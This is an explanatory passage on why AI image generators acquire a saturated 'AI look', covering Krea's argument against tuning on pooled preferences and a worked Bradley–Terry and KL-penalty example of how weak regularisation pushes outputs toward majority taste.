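Not everyone who talks about the "AI look" means colour. *The Rise of Opinionated Models* lists shiny, bright pictures, waxy skin and too much background blur, and a Hacker News commenter complained of waxy skin and shallow depth of field. A developer's report that users dislike the look is therefore good evidence of dissatisfaction but only weak evidence about saturation. Developers know first-hand how they trained a model, but they can't tell which change mattered from a release that changes the data, the preference labels and the guidance together. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues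 list post-training, the stage that includes reward tuning, among the sources of recent progress in photorealism and other abilities, so Krea sees benefits as well as harm from that stage.

Krea also claims that, in matters of taste, tuning a model on everyone's preferences at once is a mistake. It gives the example of one user who loves high fashion photography and another who loves minimalist drawings. Merging their choices produces a model that pleases neither.

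Tuning on pooled ratings can favour the majority's taste more strongly than the ratings do. Suppose 60% of raters choose the vivid version of a picture and 40% the muted one. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the vivid version a score advantage of $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$. If the base model makes both versions equally often, tuning with KL penalty weight $\beta$ makes the vivid version $e^{0.405/\beta}$ times as likely as the muted one. At $\beta=1$, 60% of the pictures come out vivid, which matches the raters. At $\beta=0.1$ the figure is 98%, and with no penalty the model makes only vivid pictures. So even when the reward model reflects the raters' choices accurately, the 40% who prefer muted colour almost never get it if the penalty is weak. Krea instead tunes on the choices of people with a shared taste, which serves those people better but means everyone else needs a different model.
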